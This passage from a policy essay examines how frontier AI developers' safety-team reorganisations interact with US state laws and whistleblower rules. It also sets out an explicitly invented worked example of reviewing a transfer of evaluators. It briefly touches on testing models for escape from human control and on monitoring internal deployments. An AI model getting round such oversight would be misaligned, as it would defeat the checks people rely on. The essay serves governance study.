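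California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The rule is good, but it gives companies a reason to write little about their safety staff. If a company promises in its framework to keep its evaluation team independent of research, merging the two teams later could be a violation unless it amends the framework first, while a promise of "appropriate expertise" carries no such risk.

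The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same 30-day rule. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and three contact people, and renew it when that information changes materially. A new contact person could therefore require a new filing, but closing the team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons would not.

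An earlier version of the Act would have required companies to designate senior compliance staff, but the amendments replaced that requirement with the published framework, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. The state could still become stricter, because its Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S10456*, a bill that was in committee in mid-2026, would require an office in that department to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks.

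In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed would require auditors to assess a company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel." Auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay can't depend on their findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

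An auditor with those instructions could notice that a head of safety had kept her title but lost her authority. But the audits are annual, so one might come eleven months after the move. The audit requirement doesn't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

California's whistleblower rules will probably matter most to evaluators who object to a move. A large developer must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its directors, except any director a report accuses. A company can't remove this reporting channel by reorganising. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

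These rules have two gaps that matter in a reorganisation. First, they cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of the most serious incidents, so an evaluator who moves to an ordinary product job may lose this protection, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply. Second, the employee must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. A warning that the safety team will lose its seat at the launch meeting probably doesn't meet that standard, even if it is the most useful warning the employee could give.

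### What researchers have proposed

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to halt a deployment without being overruled by the managers under pressure to ship. They also want companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them up by a route that bypasses those managers. A written answer would have helped at NASA, where managers senior to those on the teleconference never learned that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the Challenger launch. Written answers take little effort, and a company could start giving them without moving anybody.

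They also suggest a pre-mortem before each deployment, in which participants imagine that the release has ended in disaster and write down the decisions that led there. The method would work just as well for a reorganisation. It is probably better at finding forgotten jobs than asking "what could go wrong?", because people have to say who did what on which day.

Barkett and colleagues doubt that adding rules will be enough, because organisations can drift towards disaster while following their rules. Any review of a reorganisation therefore needs someone who can block the change.

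Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, recommend that an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board supervise decisions about a company's internal use of its models and enforce its policies through technical monitoring and human review. A company that plans a reorganisation around its public launches could easily overlook these decisions, which come earlier. A board of research executives would add little independence, so it matters who appoints its members.

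Jonas Schuett's work on the three lines of defence and internal audit helps a developer see what a move would change. Evaluators who join a research group move from the second line to the first, so someone else has to take over their checks. Internal auditors could examine whether anyone has.

These proposals mostly concern how a company should be organised, rather than how it should move from one structure to another. Hazardous industries have more experience with such changes. A developer could adapt the British regulator's three-step method and, following Licence Condition 36, give someone outside management the power to stop the change.

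### A worked example

The developer in this example and its figures are invented. It has a catastrophic-risk team of 24 people, including the head, who reports to the chief executive. The team tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons or hacking, and looks for signs that it could escape human control. The head attends the launch meeting and can hold a launch for ten working days, after which the chief executive decides.

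The vice-president for research proposes to move 21 of the 24 safety staff into three research groups on 1 March, so that they can test models during training. Their head and two colleagues would remain as a small risk office. The chief operating officer runs the review because neither the vice-president, who wants the move, nor the head, who would lose most of her staff, is impartial.

The reviewers start by listing every duty the team holds. They interview the evaluators as well as reading job descriptions, and ask each of them what they did in the week before the last launch. The most important duties are these:

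| Duty | Who does it now | Owner under the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model for dangerous abilities | Evaluators | The same people, in research groups | Passes |
| Write one report on all the dangers together | Head | Head | Passes, if the groups send her their raw results |
| Approve a model for use by the company's own staff | Head's deputy | Head's deputy | Passes |
| Hold a launch | Head | Head | Passes |
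| Study reports of misuse after release | Two evaluators | One of them, with a named stand-in | Passes |
| Repeat the tests after a late change to a model | An evaluator on a weekly rota | "The group concerned" | Fails |

The last duty wasn't in anyone's job description. The reviewers found it through a pre-mortem, in which one evaluator imagined that product engineers had replaced a filter two days before launch and nobody had tested the new one.

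#### Repairing the duty that failed

The filter protects against all three dangers, so each research group could assume that another would do the work. Under the plan, the test results would also arrive too late. Engineers usually finish the final version of a model 48 hours before launch. The risk team has its own reserved computers and can repeat all the tests in 30 hours. In the research groups, the tests would first wait about 20 hours in the ordinary queue, so the results would arrive after about 50 hours, two hours after the launch.

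An evaluator who wanted those two hours would have to ask her research manager, who reports to the vice-president responsible for the launch date. She might get them, but she would have no result to justify the delay because the tests wouldn't have finished.

The company fixes the plan by giving the duty to the risk office and leaving two more evaluators there, so that 19 people move and five stay. The office keeps the reserved computers. The company also changes its launch software to block any version of the model that the office hasn't tested. Microsoft released a model to users in India without its joint safety board's clearance, and a rule alone might not prevent a similar release.

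The reviewers then try the repair on last year's model. They make a small change to the model and time the tests, which take 41 hours because only one evaluator knows how to restart a program that often crashes. He writes instructions, and a colleague finishes the second trial in 31 hours. If the company had approved the repair without a trial, it would have discovered during a launch that only one person could restart the program.

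With this fix, the two evaluators who stay behind will see less of the models in training, though the move was meant to let safety staff see more.

#### The five links, before and after

The reviewers next compare the evaluators' connections to a launch under the old structure and the new one.

| Link | Before | Under the plan | What the review adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Model arrives four weeks before launch | Weekly access during training | Nothing |
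| Seat where the decision is made | Head attends and manages the evaluators | Head attends but no longer manages most of them | One evaluator from each group attends with her |
| Hold authority | Head, for ten working days | The same | Launch software enforces the hold |
| Escalation route | Evaluator to head | Evaluator to research manager | Written right to go straight to the head or the board's risk committee |
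| Secure resources and jobs | Head sets pay and computing budget | Vice-president for research sets both | Head decides the evaluators' ratings for safety work |

The original plan improves the first link but weakens the second, fourth and fifth. If the developer had announced the move, it would probably have mentioned only the improvement. The last repair is the least satisfactory because the vice-president still controls promotions and could slow an evaluator's career without giving her a bad rating. The reviewers record this as a remaining risk.

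#### The launch calendar

The developer plans to launch a model on 22 March, and the four weeks of testing start on 22 February. If the safety staff moved on 1 March, one week into the tests, evaluators would be changing managers and desks while trying to finish. The next launch is on 31 May, and its tests start on 3 May.

The reviewers propose 5 April instead, which leaves two weeks after the first launch to deal with early problems and four weeks before the next round of tests. They also mark 17 May, when the company's own staff will get the new model, because the deputy has to approve that release too. The old rota continues until the risk office has repeated the tests for one real launch.

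#### Sign-off and conditions for reversal

The board's risk committee decides whether the move goes ahead, with advice from the internal auditor. The auditor speaks separately to each person in the table of duties and asks what they have agreed to do. If someone doesn't know about one of their duties, the company hasn't really assigned it.

Several hacking evaluators object in writing that the vice-president will control their promotions. The vice-president replies in writing, and the committee reads both. The committee could refuse the move, but it approves it on the condition that the developer completes the repairs before transferring anyone. The developer then updates its framework to name the people who can hold a launch. It sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days and publishes it, with the reasons for the change, within the 30 days California allows.

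The committee also decides in advance to reconsider if the company ever launches without the final tests, if four or more of the 19 evaluators leave within six months, or if the share of staff who say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns falls. The EU code gives that share as a sign of a healthy risk culture. The company runs the survey once before the move to get a baseline.

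If four of the 19 evaluators leave, the committee should ask why before deciding whether to reverse the move. If each evaluator normally has a 7.5% chance of leaving in any six months, four or more would leave about one time in twenty even if the move made no difference. But a single case of missing the final tests is enough to show that the repair has failed.

The company also has to be able to reverse the move. It keeps 19 posts in the risk office's budget for a year so that evaluators have jobs to return to. Without that money, the posts would have gone to other teams by the summer.

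#### After the next release

The company reviews the move after the 31 May launch. Suppose the head received three safety concerns before that launch, compared with an average of eight before previous launches. Evaluators might now be fixing problems with engineers during training, which would be a success, or research managers might be holding concerns back.

The reviewers can't tell from the number what happened to the other problems, so from 5 April evaluators keep a short log of every problem they raise and how the group dealt with it. If the log lists nine problems, of which six were fixed and confirmed by a repeat test and three went to the head, the move looks good so far. If four of the nine are marked "discussed, no action", the head should read those four.

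One launch is too little to judge by, especially if the model turns out not to be very dangerous, so the committee looks again after six months and after a year.

### What a review would cost

Managers will object first to the staff time the review takes. In the example, four people spend half their time on it for three weeks, or six working weeks in total. The 24 members of the team work about 1,100 weeks a year, so the review takes the equivalent of about half a percent of their time. The repairs take more resources, because the company keeps computers in reserve that researchers would like to use. It could lend them out between launches, as long as the risk office can take them back at once.

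Delay is a more serious objection, because AI developers release models every few months. The review postpones the move by five weeks. This makes no difference to the March launch, because training had finished before the move was due. But evaluators get early access to the next model five weeks later than planned, and if that model has a problem they could have caught in April, the review will have done harm.

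Some moves are too urgent to wait for a review. After a break-in, a company may want to transfer engineers into security the same day. It could do that and review the transfer within 30 days, provided that someone temporarily takes over the engineers' old duties and nobody loses the authority to delay a launch.

Even a fast-growing company that reorganises constantly doesn't have to review every move. A manager can ask whether a move changes any of the five links and skip the review if it doesn't, as when two evaluators swap desks. To stop a company from dividing a large move into small ones, the risk office could add up all transfers over 12 months and call for a review when they exceed, say, a fifth of the safety staff.

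Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) similarly warns that the EU code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing processes and ways of dividing responsibility. This is a fair objection to a rule that prescribes one structure for every company. It applies less to a review, which would let a company choose any structure that assigns each duty to someone and preserves the links.

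A head of risk with a weak team might also use the review to block a reorganisation that the company needs, and evaluators might object mainly because they dislike their new manager. In the example, somebody else runs the review and asks what happens to each duty without assuming that its present holder should keep it, which makes both problems less likely. The company can still replace an evaluator who does the job badly.

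The hardest objection to answer is that there is no evidence that such reviews prevent harm at AI developers, and the evidence from other industries is inconclusive. The case for a review therefore rests on the few resources it takes and the chance of finding a specific problem, like the retests that would have finished two hours late. A developer that found no gaps in several reviews would have good reason to shorten them.

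Companies may also hesitate to commit if their competitors don't. The cost in the example is small enough for one developer to bear alone, but the committee's power to refuse constrains the chief executive, and few will want to be the first to accept that. A regulator could put every large developer under the same rule, and New York's Department of Financial Services may already have the power to write one.
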